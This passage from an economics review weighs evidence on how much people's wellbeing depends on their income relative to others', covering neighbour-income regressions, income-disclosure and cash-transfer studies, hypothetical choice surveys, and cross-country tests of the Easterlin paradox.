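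The estimate is imprecise. Ignoring the covariance between the two coefficients, a rough 95 percent interval for α runs from 0.2 to 1.3, or from 0.4 to 1.8 with a method that allows for the skewed distribution of ratios. Luttmer cautiously concludes that the own-income slope is larger than the neighbour coefficient, but not significantly so.

The scale of the predicted earnings is a less visible choice, but it also has a large effect. Luttmer's predictions rank areas well by earnings but understate the gaps between them by about half. Engineers, for example, tend to earn more in rich areas than elsewhere, but the predictions give them all the national average. Luttmer corrected for this by multiplying the predictions by 2.19, which divides the coefficient by the same factor and doesn't change its statistical significance. Without the correction, the instrumented α would be 1.67 instead of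 0.76.

Some correction is clearly necessary, but 2.19 may be slightly too large. That factor makes predicted earnings rise one for one with actual earnings across areas. When a regression uses predicted earnings in place of actual ones, actual earnings should instead rise one for one with predicted earnings. The two are closely but not perfectly correlated (an R² of about 0.85), so the factor that achieves this is about 1.9, which gives an α of 0.90. The regression with actual 1989 earnings also suggests that a correction is needed, because its neighbour coefficient is larger than the baseline's.

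### How well the result survives Luttmer's tests

A negative neighbour coefficient could arise even if people didn't compare their incomes with their neighbours'. For instance, people who are happy by nature might settle in poorer areas because they mind rough surroundings less. To check, Luttmer added individual fixed effects, which compare the same person across two interviews. The neighbour coefficient barely changed, but its 95 percent interval widened to between −0.50 and 0.03. The test gives weak support at best, because nearly all its information comes from people who moved, and moving to a richer area usually changes more than the neighbours. Among people who stayed in their area, the standard error is 1.4 on a seven-point scale, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

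Prices could also be responsible, since places where people earn a lot tend to be expensive. To account for this, Luttmer replaced household income and home value with the national average pay for the couple's jobs. If wages in expensive places are high enough to compensate for the prices, people in the same job can afford about the same everywhere, and neighbours' earnings are no longer related to what a couple's pay will buy. The neighbour coefficient shrank from −0.208 to −0.123 but remained statistically significant, so Luttmer concluded that prices can't explain the whole effect. They could still explain a good part of it, and if the instrumented coefficient is overstated in the same proportion, α drops from 0.76 to 0.45.

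People in rich areas might also rate their happiness more strictly, so Luttmer looked at answers that leave less room for interpretation. People with richer neighbours worried more often about paying their bills and argued more with their partners about money, but not significantly more about children, sex or in-laws. The worries about bills imply an α of 0.57. They are good evidence against stricter ratings as the explanation, but not against higher prices, since high rents also make people worry about bills. Luttmer found no effect on a depression index, but that result is compatible with any α from about −1.2 to 1.1.

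The most persuasive test compares respondents by how often they socialised with neighbours. The coefficient was −0.314 for those who did so at least once a month and −0.121 for everyone else. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Rents and schools can't easily explain the difference, because they affect sociable and unsociable residents alike. How often people saw relatives, colleagues or friends from outside the neighbourhood made no significant difference. The result is only suggestive, because sociable people may still differ from others in ways that matter and this was one of four such comparisons.

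Luttmer also compared renters with owners, since higher house prices hurt renters and enrich owners. He compared households with and without children too, since richer neighbours might change the local schools. The coefficients were similar in both comparisons, which Luttmer took as evidence against housing and schools as explanations. But the standard errors are so large that the comparisons could miss a difference of about 0.2, which is as big as the baseline effect. The regressions that separate neighbours by education are even less precise. People seem to mind the earnings of neighbours with the same level of education (−0.316) much more than those of other neighbours (−0.048), but Luttmer could not reject the hypothesis that the two coefficients are equal.

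### Closer neighbours and the opposite sign

Most studies of small areas have found that people with rich neighbours tend to be more satisfied. This is surprising if people compare themselves with their neighbours, because the effect of comparison should be stronger within a few streets than across an area of 150,000 people.

Ifcher and colleagues used Gallup telephone interviews with more than 400,000 Americans in 2011 and 2012. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life. A single regression included each respondent's own income and the median incomes of their ZIP code, which has about 7,500 residents on average, and their metropolitan area, which has about 850,000. The coefficients were 0.335 for own income, 0.062 for ZIP code income and −0.173 for metropolitan income. A given rise in metropolitan income therefore lowered ladder ratings by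 about half as much as the same rise in a person's own income raised them, while a rise in ZIP code income raised ratings by about a fifth as much.

Nationwide growth would raise both medians, so the coefficients add up to −0.111 and α is 0.33. This α is probably the study's most useful figure for a growth model, though it still assumes that the two coefficients reflect only comparison.

The result also depends on the survey question. When people were asked whether they had felt happy the day before, the metropolitan coefficient was as large as the own-income slope, and the combined α is about 0.7. People's moods may be more sensitive to comparison than their judgements about their lives. Mood may also depend little on lasting income, which would make the denominator of α small.

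Ifcher and colleagues also describe earlier studies with a similar pattern. Brodeur and Flèche found that, in eight American states, the average income of a person's ZIP code raised life satisfaction about a quarter as much as their own income did, while the average income of their county lowered it by roughly the same amount. In South Africa, Kingdon and Knight found that the average income of a cluster of about 3,000 people raised satisfaction by more than own income did, which would put α below −1. The effect became negative and insignificant when they used larger areas.

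The Danish economists who studied co-workers' wages also studied neighbourhoods of about 600 households. Satisfaction with one's economic situation rose with the neighbourhood's median income, at about 60 percent of the rate for own income. The income of the wider municipality had no effect. When they added each household's income rank within the neighbourhood, the coefficient on neighbourhood income became nine times that on own income, mainly because rank accounted for much of the own-income effect. In the Danish data, people therefore benefit from outranking their neighbours and, separately, from living among rich ones. A regression without rank combines the two effects, and its coefficient on neighbourhood income is positive.

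This pattern of positive effects nearby and negative ones further away has exceptions. In a small dataset from Somerville, Massachusetts, Brodeur and Flèche found that higher incomes on a person's own street or block lowered their satisfaction, while higher incomes in the surrounding precinct raised it. They suggest that people notice what their immediate neighbours buy. *Where the streets have no name*, a 2014 conference paper, found no effect of others' incomes within either ZIP codes or Luttmer's census areas. Its respondents were far more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, co-workers and people their own age than with those of people on their street or in their town.

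Deaton and Stone used the same Gallup survey to compare the slope of wellbeing on income among individuals with the slope of average wellbeing on average income across areas. Comparison income is also higher in richer areas, so comparison should make the slope across areas flatter. In the Clark equation, the individual slope is β₁ + β₂ and the slope across areas is β₁, so α is the proportion by which the slope falls. For the ladder question, it fell by about 20 percent at most, and across ZIP codes it was steeper than among individuals. For happiness felt the day before, the slope across states was indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to an α of about 1. Both results fit the contrast that Ifcher and colleagues found between the two kinds of question.

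### What else the neighbour coefficient contains

Rich neighbours bring more than an unfavourable comparison. Their taxes pay for schools and parks. Their demand for housing raises rents. Their success may indicate what other people in the area can expect to earn. People may also simply be glad that their neighbours are doing well. In a 2016 draft of their paper, Ifcher and colleagues wrote person A's wellbeing as

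U_A = V[Y_A, PG(Y_B), CL(Y_B), E(Y_B), Y_B]

where Y_A is A's income, Y_B is the neighbours' income, PG is public goods, CL is the cost of living and E is A's expected future income. A rise in the neighbours' income then changes A's wellbeing by

(∂V/∂PG)(∂PG/∂Y_B) + (∂V/∂CL)(∂CL/∂Y_B) + (∂V/∂E)(∂E/∂Y_B) + ∂V/∂Y_B

A regression that includes only own and neighbours' income estimates this whole sum. The first term is positive because richer areas have better public goods, and the second is negative because living there costs more. The expectations term is positive if neighbours' success is good news for A, as colleagues' pay was for Danish workers, but negative if A thinks good jobs are limited. The last term is the direct effect, which combines comparison with any pleasure A takes in the neighbours' good fortune.

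Only the direct effect belongs in α. A growth model already counts better schools and parks as consumption, just as it counts future raises, and it measures income after inflation. Reading the whole coefficient as comparison would make α too low where public goods dominate and too high where living costs do. Public goods and living costs could also explain why the coefficient changes sign with distance. Schools and safety vary between neighbourhoods, while housing and labour markets span a whole region, so the coefficient should reflect public goods more in small areas and prices more in large ones.

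People like living in rich places. In the Gallup data, the income of the ZIP code raises satisfaction with one's city about seven times as much as own income does. In Luttmer's working paper, controlling for satisfaction with the city or town made the neighbour coefficient at the second interview more negative, moving it from −0.280 to −0.307. The pleasure of living in a nicer place had apparently hidden some of the harm from richer neighbours.

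Ifcher and colleagues tried to control for the other effects with rough measures of each. They used other residents' average ladder scores and satisfaction with their city to represent public goods, median rents to represent living costs, and where respondents thought they would stand on the ladder in five years to represent expectations. The last column below is the sum of the two neighbour coefficients divided by the own-income slope.

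| Controls added | ZIP-code income | Metropolitan income | Own income | α if both areas get richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.062 | −0.173 | 0.335 | 0.33 |
| Public goods | 0.009 | −0.252 | 0.335 | 0.73 |
| Living costs | 0.055 | 0.009 | 0.334 | −0.19 |
| Expectations | 0.048 | −0.194 | 0.239 | 0.61 |
| All of these | 0.008 | −0.046 | 0.239 | 0.16 |

With all the controls, neither neighbour coefficient differs significantly from zero. Ifcher and colleagues conclude either that comparison has no effect here or that goodwill towards neighbours cancels it out. However, the standard error of the metropolitan coefficient is large enough that α could still be about 0.5.

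Each control is open to objection. Median rent reflects what people in a region earn and how well they live, as well as what a given flat costs. Because a home is one of the most visible things people buy, controlling for rent may remove part of the comparison effect along with the effect of prices. Other residents' ladder scores are a strange measure of public goods, because comparison would lower those scores too. Controlling for expected future wellbeing absorbs some of the benefit of own income, reducing its slope from 0.335 to 0.239. Dividing by the original slope would lower the α in the expectations row from 0.61 to 0.44.

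The low α depends almost entirely on controlling for rent, and other studies disagree about the effect of such controls. Ifcher and colleagues note that Luttmer's negative effect persisted in the journal version when the regression included local housing prices, and that Brodeur and Flèche controlled for housing prices throughout and still found a negative county effect. So living costs probably account for part of the negative regional coefficient, but it is too early to attribute all of it to them.

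The average also combines groups with very different results. Ifcher and colleagues looked separately at people who earned less than their ZIP code's median and lived in a ZIP code poorer than its region. In this group, whose median income was $18,000, the signs reversed. People with richer immediate neighbours had lower ladder scores, and people in richer regions had higher ones. With all the controls, the ZIP-code coefficient was −0.169 for this group, the same size as the own-income slope, and close to zero for everyone else. If this reflects a real difference in how much people compare, α for immediate neighbours is near 1 in this group and near 0 among the rest. Luttmer, by contrast, found no difference between couples above and below their area's average earnings.

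All these regressions would underestimate α if Americans also measure themselves against a national standard of living, perhaps one they see on television. The regressions compare people in different parts of one country, so they can only detect comparisons with people nearby. A national standard is the same for every respondent and drops out of the regression, even though national growth would raise it.

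### Disclosure, lotteries and cash transfers

Some researchers have avoided these problems by studying events that change what people know about others' incomes, or that change others' incomes by chance.

The best example of a change in what people know about others' incomes comes from Norway. Tax records there had long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, and Norwegians could look up what their neighbours, colleagues and relatives earned. This didn't change anyone's income, local schools or prices. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia (2020) found in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* that after the records went online, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people widened by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent.

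These figures give a lower bound for α. If the happiness gap before 2001 is set at 100, the gap afterwards was 129. If the extra 29 came from comparison, comparison made up at least 29/129, or 22 percent, of the later gap. The minimum for life satisfaction is 17 percent. The true share is higher if people compared incomes before the change, which seems likely. For example, if half of the original gap was due to comparison, α for happiness would be 0.61 after disclosure. The bound assumes that disclosure affected wellbeing only through comparison, defined broadly to include being treated better or worse by people who have looked up your income. It also describes a society in which incomes are unusually visible.

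Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed the pay of everyone at the university, and later surveyed those employees and others about their jobs. Among people paid less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had received the message were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more likely to say they would look for a new one. The message did not affect people above the median. The experiment shows that comparison with colleagues can hurt, at least among those who turn out to be paid less, but it does not provide an estimate of α. It changed information and not income, so there is no own-income slope to divide by.

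The asymmetry is a problem for the Clark equation, which implies that learning they are ahead should please people about as much as learning they are behind upsets them. Ferrer-i-Carbonell found a similar asymmetry between Germans above and below their group's average income. The Danish workers, by contrast, were pleased when their colleagues earned more. If the prospect of a raise explains the Danish result, lower-paid staff at the University of California may simply have had less chance of one.

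Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode, typically about 20 households, and gives cash and a new BMW to residents who have bought tickets. Residents without tickets get nothing, so chance alone determines which non-players end up living next to winners. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found that non-players next door to winners spent more on cars than non-players elsewhere. They found no clear effect on happiness for either the neighbours or the winners.

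The car purchases suggest that neighbours' consumption influences what people buy. This is a sign of comparison, but there are other possible explanations, such as people learning about a model from their neighbours. The ratio α is the neighbours' loss of wellbeing divided by the winners' gain, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so α could be almost anything. A one-off prize is also a poor proxy for a permanent rise in income.

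Cash transfers in Kenya come closest to providing a value for α. The charity GiveDirectly gave large sums to randomly chosen poor households, so researchers could measure the effects of a household's own gain and of its neighbours' gains in the same villages and on the same scale. Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro (2015) found in *Your Gain Is My Pain* that transfers to neighbours reduced a household's life satisfaction by more than its own transfer increased it. This would put α above 1.

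There are good reasons not to apply that value to general growth. The researchers did not find a similar effect on other measures of psychological wellbeing, such as depression and stress, and the loss of life satisfaction seemed to fade with time. People who saw a stranger give the household next door several months' income might have resented being passed over, which would not happen if everyone's income rose. The neighbours' own consumption and assets also fell somewhat, so part of their dissatisfaction may have been about absolute losses.

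A later and larger Kenyan trial shows that cash transfers can also make neighbours richer. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues followed transfers of about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households. Consumption rose substantially among households that had received nothing, because recipients spent the money locally, and prices hardly changed. In a village like that, a neighbour's windfall makes other people richer but lowers their income relative to the recipient's, and the two effects would partly cancel in their reported satisfaction. Randomising who gets the money removes the problem of people choosing where to live, but researchers still need to measure what neighbours gained or lost before they can calculate α.

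## Choices between imagined societies

Researchers who ask people to choose between imaginary societies avoid this measurement problem, because they set the incomes themselves. If someone chooses a lower income to be ahead of others, the amount they give up shows how much they value being ahead, and researchers can calculate α from it.

### How one answer limits α

The best-known question of this kind comes from *Is More Always Better?* (1998), a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway carried out at an American university. Respondents chose between two situations in which a dollar buys the same amount:

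- They earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000.
- They earn $100,000 a year and other people earn $200,000.

Choosing $50,000 means giving up half of one's income to have twice as much as other people instead of half as much. In the ratio form, with incomes in thousands of dollars, the two situations are equally good if

50/25^α = 100/200^α

This simplifies to 8^α = 2, so α = ln 2 / ln 8 = 0.33. In the difference form, the two societies are equally good if 50 − 25α = 100 − 200α, which gives α = 50/175 = 0.29. People who choose $50,000 have an α above this threshold, and those who choose $100,000 have one below it.

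In both forms, the curvature of utility, γ, affects how much better one situation is than the other, but not which is better. Researchers can therefore estimate α from these choices without knowing γ.

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, report that 48 percent of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose the lower income that put them ahead. The median α is therefore just below the threshold. The mean is much less certain, because one question doesn't show how far people are from the threshold. If everyone's α lies between 0 and 1, the same split fits any mean from 0.16 to 0.65 in the ratio form. (Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared least about relative position when the choice was about holidays, and Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007), in *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*,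 likewise found that Swedes cared much more about their relative position in income and cars than in leisure and car safety.)

### A series of choices

Several questions with different thresholds can narrow the range for each person. In *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) repeatedly asked Swedish students in which of two societies an imagined grandchild would be most content. In one pair, the grandchild earned $2,500 a month in a society where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 in a society where the average was $2,000. The threshold for this pair is about 0.2 in both forms.

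Most of the students cared about relative income, but absolute income usually mattered to them too. Alpizar and colleagues say the Swedish results agree with Solnick and Hemenway's 48 percent once both are on the same scale. This suggests that the Swedish students' median α was also about a third.

Alpizar and colleagues then put a longer series of questions to 325 students at the University of Costa Rica. The figures here come from their working paper, and the journal article followed in 2005. In the richer society, the grandchild always earned 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000) and the average was 360,000. In the poorer society the average was always 240,000, but the grandchild's income, y, fell from one question to the next. The threshold in the ratio form is

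α = ln(300,000/y) / ln(360,000/240,000)

and in the difference form it is (300,000 − y)/(360,000 − 240,000).

| Grandchild's income in the poorer society (colones) | Threshold, ratio form | Threshold, difference form | Share choosing the poorer society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| 285,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 57% |
| 270,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 52% |
| 245,000 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 43% |
| 220,000 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 35% |
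| 210,000 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 34% |
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 31% |

A student who chooses the poorer society when the grandchild's income there is 270,000 colones, but not when it is 245,000, has an α between 0.25 and 0.5 in the ratio form. The shares leave out the 13.5 percent of students who rejected the poorer society and then chose it later at an even lower income. The median α is between 0.25 and 0.5. Alpizar and colleagues gave each student the middle value of their range and calculated a mean of 0.45 in the ratio form and 0.40 in the difference form.

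Few students are near these averages. Of the 283 consistent students, 123 refused to give up even 15,000 colones to put the grandchild ahead. When the grandchild's income was 300,000 in both societies, 62 of them chose the richer society and 61 the poorer. One would expect an even split like this from people who care only about absolute income, since they have no reason to prefer either society. So α is probably zero, or close to it, for about 44 percent of the sample.

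The 31 percent of students who chose the poorer society every time are at the high end. The last question they answered is close to the one that matters for Jones's model. At 200,000 colones, the grandchild earns five-sixths of the average in both societies, and everybody in the richer society earns 50 percent more. By still choosing the poorer society, these students in effect rejected growth that reaches everyone.

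That vote requires an α above 1 in the ratio form. An α above 0.83 is enough in the difference form, because the grandchild is 60,000 colones below the average in the richer society and only 40,000 below it in the poorer one. But Johansson-Stenman and colleagues found that the ratio form fitted their students' choices better. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some of the students at both extremes followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the society with the lower average. A rule saves effort, and it may also suit people who like to see themselves as indifferent to status or realistic about it.

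The estimate depends heavily on these students. Without the 87 who always chose the poorer society, the mean in the ratio form falls from 0.45 to 0.19. Also leaving out the 62 who always chose the richer society raises it to 0.30.

If the extreme answers are sincere, a growth model that uses the mean α could give wrong results even if that mean is correct. Suppose γ is 2 and everyone's consumption rises 50-fold. On a scale where today's consumption is 1 and infinite consumption would add 1 unit of wellbeing, a person with an α of 0.5 gains 0.86 units in the ratio form. Someone with an α of 0 gains 0.98, and someone with an α of 1 gains nothing. A population split evenly between 0 and 1 gains an average of only 0.49 units per person, although its mean α is also 0.5.

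### How the estimates differ between groups

Means in other samples range from below 0.3 to about 0.7. *It Is Better to Be the Head of a Chicken* (Carlsson and Qin, 2008) reports its own results from rural China and gives most of the other figures for comparison.

| Sample | Mean α |
|---|---|
| American university, Solnick and Hemenway (implied by a single question) | 0.33 |
| Costa Rican students, Alpizar and colleagues | 0.45 (ratio form), 0.40 (difference form) |
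| Random sample of Swedes, Carlsson and colleagues | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Vietnamese farmers | 0.28 |
| Chinese farmers, Carlsson and Qin, grandchild below the average in the richer society | 0.51 |
| Chinese farmers, Carlsson and Qin, grandchild above the average in both societies | 0.42 |

The Vietnamese farmers fit the idea that poor people have a low α because they need what money buys more urgently, but the Chinese farmers don't. Carlsson and Qin interviewed 210 people at home in Guizhou, then China's poorest province, and read every question aloud. In the first three questions, the grandchild earned 3,600 yuan a month in the richer society, where the average was 4,000. In the poorer society the average was 2,200, and the grandchild earned 3,150 in the first question, 2,700 in the second and 2,250 in the third. Even at 2,250 yuan, 38 percent less than in the richer society, 46 percent of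 the farmers chose the poorer one, while 43 percent rejected it at 3,150. Only the remaining 11 percent had an α between 0.25 and 0.75, so the Chinese answers have the same two peaks as the Costa Rican ones.

Three more questions placed the grandchild above the average in both societies. The mean dropped from 0.51 to 0.42, and the median from 0.5 to 0.25. Carlsson and Qin take this as a sign that people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. The same seemed to be true of low-paid staff at the University of California and Germans below their group's average.

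A dislike of inequality could have the same effect, though. In the questions where the grandchild was always ahead, the richer society was also more equal. The gap between the grandchild's income and the average was 200 yuan there, compared with 650 to 1,550 yuan in the poorer society. In the first set of questions, by contrast, a farmer who simply dislikes inequality had a reason to choose the poorer society at 2,250 yuan, where the gap was 50 yuan instead of 400.

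Carlsson and Qin connect the high Chinese figures with the country's rapid growth and rising inequality, which left farmers far behind people in the cities. This is plausible, but comparing two groups of farmers can't establish it. Chinese people in general also don't seem unusual. In another study by Solnick and colleagues, 59 percent of Chinese university students preferred to be better off in relative terms, and their answers differed little from those of American students.

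Comparisons within a country don't show a consistent effect of income either. In Costa Rica, students with richer parents cared less about relative income, but *Positional concern, gender, and household expenditures* found that richer farming households in the Chinese province of Yunnan cared more. These differences between people may reflect upbringing or expectations, so they are weak evidence of how the same person's α would change as their income grew.

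Researchers can get closer to that question by changing the incomes in the imaginary societies. In a later survey, Solnick and Hemenway asked about the original incomes and about incomes four times as high. The share who chose to be ahead was 33 percent at the original incomes and 48 percent at the higher ones. A constant α in the ratio form predicts no change, because multiplying every income by four leaves the threshold at 0.33. The additive form can explain the increase. If the absolute term has a curvature of 2 and the comparison term is logarithmic, the weight on comparison needed for someone to choose being ahead is a quarter as large at the higher incomes.

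*Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) points out that earlier studies of income levels asked the same people about each level without randomising the order. Mageli randomly assigned Americans to choose between incomes at a low, medium or high level, each twice the one before. Their choices still depended on the level, although choices about houses and holidays did not. The income result adds to the doubt about applying an α estimated at today's incomes to Jones's scenario.

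### What else the answers may reflect

Respondents may fill in details that the question leaves out. They might assume that a society with a high average income has better hospitals, which would make α look too low, or more expensive housing, which would make it look too high. To prevent this, Alpizar and colleagues told students that the two societies were identical apart from incomes, and stressed that prices and available goods were the same. This seems to have worked reasonably well, because if many students had imagined better hospitals in the richer society, more of those who cared only about absolute income should have chosen it when the grandchild's own income was the same in both.

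Some people may also be reluctant to give an answer that makes them look envious. This is one reason researchers ask about a grandchild, since wanting a grandchild to do well is more respectable than wanting to be ahead oneself. Asking about a grandchild also helps respondents set aside their present income, which they would otherwise use as a reference point. Researchers assume that respondents will apply their own tastes because they know nothing about the grandchild's, but some may answer according to what they think matters to people in general.

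Mageli tested this device on 1,119 Americans, randomly assigned to choose either for themselves or for a grandchild. Those choosing a home for a grandchild were significantly more likely to put relative size first. The two groups did not differ significantly on income, so the estimates for grandchildren are probably a fair guide to what people would say about themselves. The test can't detect envy that respondents conceal in both versions.

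Dislike of inequality is harder to exclude. Alpizar and colleagues repeatedly reminded students to choose the best society for the grandchild, not the best society overall. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues estimated aversion to inequality separately and found that their students had a fair amount of it, as well as a strong concern for relative income. Mageli added a third option to each question. In the version with the lowest incomes, respondents could choose between:

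- $2,000 a month where the average is $2,300
- $1,700 where the average is $1,400
- $1,700 where the average is also $1,700

The equal society offers less money than the first option and less status than the second, so only people who value equality for its own sake have a reason to choose it. Without that option, they would have to pick one of the other two, and the researcher would misread their answer as evidence about α. The Costa Rican and Chinese questions did not offer an equal society.

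Questions about "the average income in society" also leave the reference group vague. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offered mid-career Finns their true income rank, calculated from official registers. One randomly selected group of the 6,642 participants could choose which rank to see. In that group, 45 percent asked for their rank within their occupation, about 20 percent each for their rank among people of their age and among people with their level of education, 10 percent for their rank in their municipality, and only 5 percent for their rank in the country as a whole.

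This doesn't prove that people are indifferent to the national average. Metsälampi and colleagues conclude that most participants wanted information they could use, for instance in pay negotiations, and national rank is not much help with those. But it does mean that respondents could interpret the imaginary average in different ways. If they picture their future colleagues and friends earning it, their answers cover every comparison that general growth would affect, which gives the α to use in a growth model. The estimates are too low if respondents picture strangers instead.

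### Choices and happiness

All these methods also assume that people know what would make them, or a grandchild, content. The questions print the average income right next to the respondent's own, though people rarely know what others earn in everyday life. Drawing attention to the average probably makes α too high. Alpizar and colleagues raise a similar concern about their questions on specific goods, which make an insurance policy as visible as a car when in real life it is less so. But people may also not foresee how quickly they would get used to a larger income, in which case they would overestimate its absolute benefit and α would be too low.

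In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked respondents which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. For example, one job offered more pay and less sleep, and the other less pay and more sleep. The two answers agreed in roughly four cases out of five.

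The disagreements followed a pattern. Among options they expected to make them equally happy, people tended to prefer the one with more of certain other things, including social status. Choices may therefore give status more weight than its effect on happiness justifies, which would make estimates of α from choices higher than those from happiness surveys. A reversal rate of one in five is also large enough to matter when opinion is almost evenly split. If it applied to Solnick and Hemenway's question, the share who thought they would be happier ahead of others could be anywhere from 28 to 68 percent, although reversals in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

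People may mispredict their own happiness, so a better test compares their choices with how satisfied they actually are. Andrew Clark, Claudia Senik and Katsunori Yamada did this in *When Experienced and Decision Utility Concur*, using an internet survey in Japan. They estimated how much others' income matters from a regression of reported happiness, and again from hypothetical choices by people in the same survey. The two methods gave similar results.

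This agreement is valuable because the methods have different weaknesses. A happiness regression can confuse comparison with high prices or good public services. A hypothetical choice can hold these constant, but it relies on people's predictions, which the regression doesn't. Both sets of errors could still lead to the same answer, but that would be a coincidence. One Japanese survey also can't show that the methods agree elsewhere. In the United States, for example, Luttmer's instrumented estimate of 0.76 is more than twice the median from Solnick and Hemenway's question.

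### Evidence from real decisions

Some economists worry less about the details of the survey design than about respondents having nothing at stake. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is structured and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income.

Some evidence supports the point about structure. Solnick and Hemenway asked whether people would rather have one week of holiday when others have none, or two weeks when others have four. Only 20 percent chose one week. Alpizar and colleagues asked a holiday question with almost the same threshold, about 0.25, and roughly half of their students chose to be ahead. The samples came from different countries, but part of the gap may also be due to the numbers. Being ahead meant a large sacrifice in the first study,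 one week of holiday instead of two, whereas the students in Costa Rica chose between 20 days and 18.

The argument about actual choices is less convincing, because most such choices leave other people's incomes unchanged and so can't reveal α. In the Yunnan survey, women who stated more concern about relative income lived in households that spent more on visible goods, and this link was significantly different for men. This suggests that some of the answers reflect real preferences, but it doesn't show whether α is the right size.

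Migration is more informative, since it changes both a person's income and the incomes around them. In *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, the economist David Friedman argues that people who move from a poor country to a rich one usually become richer in absolute terms but poorer relative to those around them. He says he has no data, but his impression is that many more people move in this direction than the other way, and he concludes that absolute wealth must matter more.

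Applied to migration, the calculation from the hypothetical choices gives only an upper limit on α. Suppose a migrant's income quadruples, while the average income around them becomes ten times as high. In the ratio form, moving is worthwhile if α is below ln 4 / ln 10, or 0.60. This migrant's decision to move would therefore rule out a value as high as the 0.76 from Luttmer's data, but not 0.2 or 0.5. Even that limit assumes that migrants compare themselves with their new neighbours. If they still compare themselves with people back home, moving raises their relative income too, and someone with an α of 1 would still go.

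## National income and average happiness

Migration shows which countries people would rather live in, and surveys can show how satisfied residents of rich and poor countries are with their lives. If people compare themselves with others in their country, the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor countries should be smaller than the gap between rich and poor people in the same country, and α determines how much smaller.

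### The slope-ratio test

The comparison that Deaton and Stone made between individuals and American areas also works for countries. If everyone's reference group is their own country, the slope within a country is β₁ + β₂ and the slope between countries is β₁. Average satisfaction therefore rises with national income at 1 − α times the own-income slope, and

α = 1 − (slope between countries) / (slope within countries)

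For example, suppose satisfaction within each country rises by 0.40 standard deviations for each unit of log income (a 2.7-fold rise in income), and one country is four times as rich as another. If only absolute income matters, people in the richer country should be 0.40 × ln 4 = 0.55 standard deviations more satisfied. If the measured gap is 0.28 instead, the slope between countries is 0.20 and α is 0.5. If there is no gap, α is 1.

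Inequality complicates this slightly. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, average the equation over a country's residents and get

average satisfaction = constant + β₁ ln ȳ − (β₁ + β₂) × MLD

where ȳ is the country's average income. MLD is the mean log deviation, a measure of inequality: the logarithm of average income minus the average of log income. It is zero if everyone earns the same. An extra $1,000 raises the national average equally whoever receives it, but it adds less to the satisfaction of a rich person than a poor one. More unequal countries should therefore be less satisfied at a given average income, even if nobody compares. Across countries this hardly affects the test, because inequality is only weakly related to national income. It matters a great deal for the United States, where inequality and average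 income have risen together.

### Easterlin's paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin was the first to compare national income with average happiness, in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). In every national survey, richer people were clearly happier than poorer ones, but the differences in average happiness between countries looked small and uncertain. In one set of surveys, 10 of 14 countries had average ratings within about half a point of the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale. Easterlin concluded that people judge their income against what others in their society have, which amounts to an α near 1.

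By 1995 Easterlin accepted that people in richer countries tend to be happier, and he based his case on trends over time within countries. Income per person in Japan increased fivefold between 1958 and 1987 with no apparent rise in average satisfaction. Americans had not become happier either. In nine European countries, incomes rose by 25 to 50 percent between 1973 and 1989, and satisfaction drifted up in some and down in others.

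Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor restated the claim in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020). They agree that happiness goes with income at any one time, both within and among countries, but find no significant relationship between the long-term growth rates of the two. They think social comparison is the main reason. (People may also get used to higher incomes, which would keep the trend flat even if α were zero.)

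If the own-income slope is 0.40 and α is zero, the European growth that Easterlin studied should have raised satisfaction by only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations over 16 years. A rise that small would be easy to miss in a noisy annual survey, so a flat trend is weak evidence that income has no effect. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008) make this their main objection in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, arguing that Easterlin had treated a lack of statistical significance as evidence of no relationship. When they reanalysed the five earliest international surveys, which date from the 1940s to 1965, the slopes between countries averaged 0.45, and three of the five were statistically significant.

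### Slopes within and between countries

Later surveys cover many more countries, especially poor ones. Sacks and colleagues used the Gallup World Poll, the World Values Survey and a 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center to estimate both slopes on the same scale, in standard deviations of satisfaction per unit of log income. The α columns below show the values the formula gives for their slopes.

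| Survey | Slope within countries, as measured | Slope within countries, adjusted for temporary income | Slope between countries | α, measured slope | α, adjusted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup World Poll | 0.232 | 0.422 | 0.378 | −0.63 | 0.10 |
| World Values Survey | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.364 | −0.60 | 0.12 |
| Pew survey | 0.283 | 0.515 | 0.231 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

Sacks and colleagues conclude that relative income plays "at best a minor role" in life satisfaction. The results clearly contradict the original version of the paradox, since an α of 1 would mean a slope of zero between countries. The size of that role depends on the adjustment in the third column.

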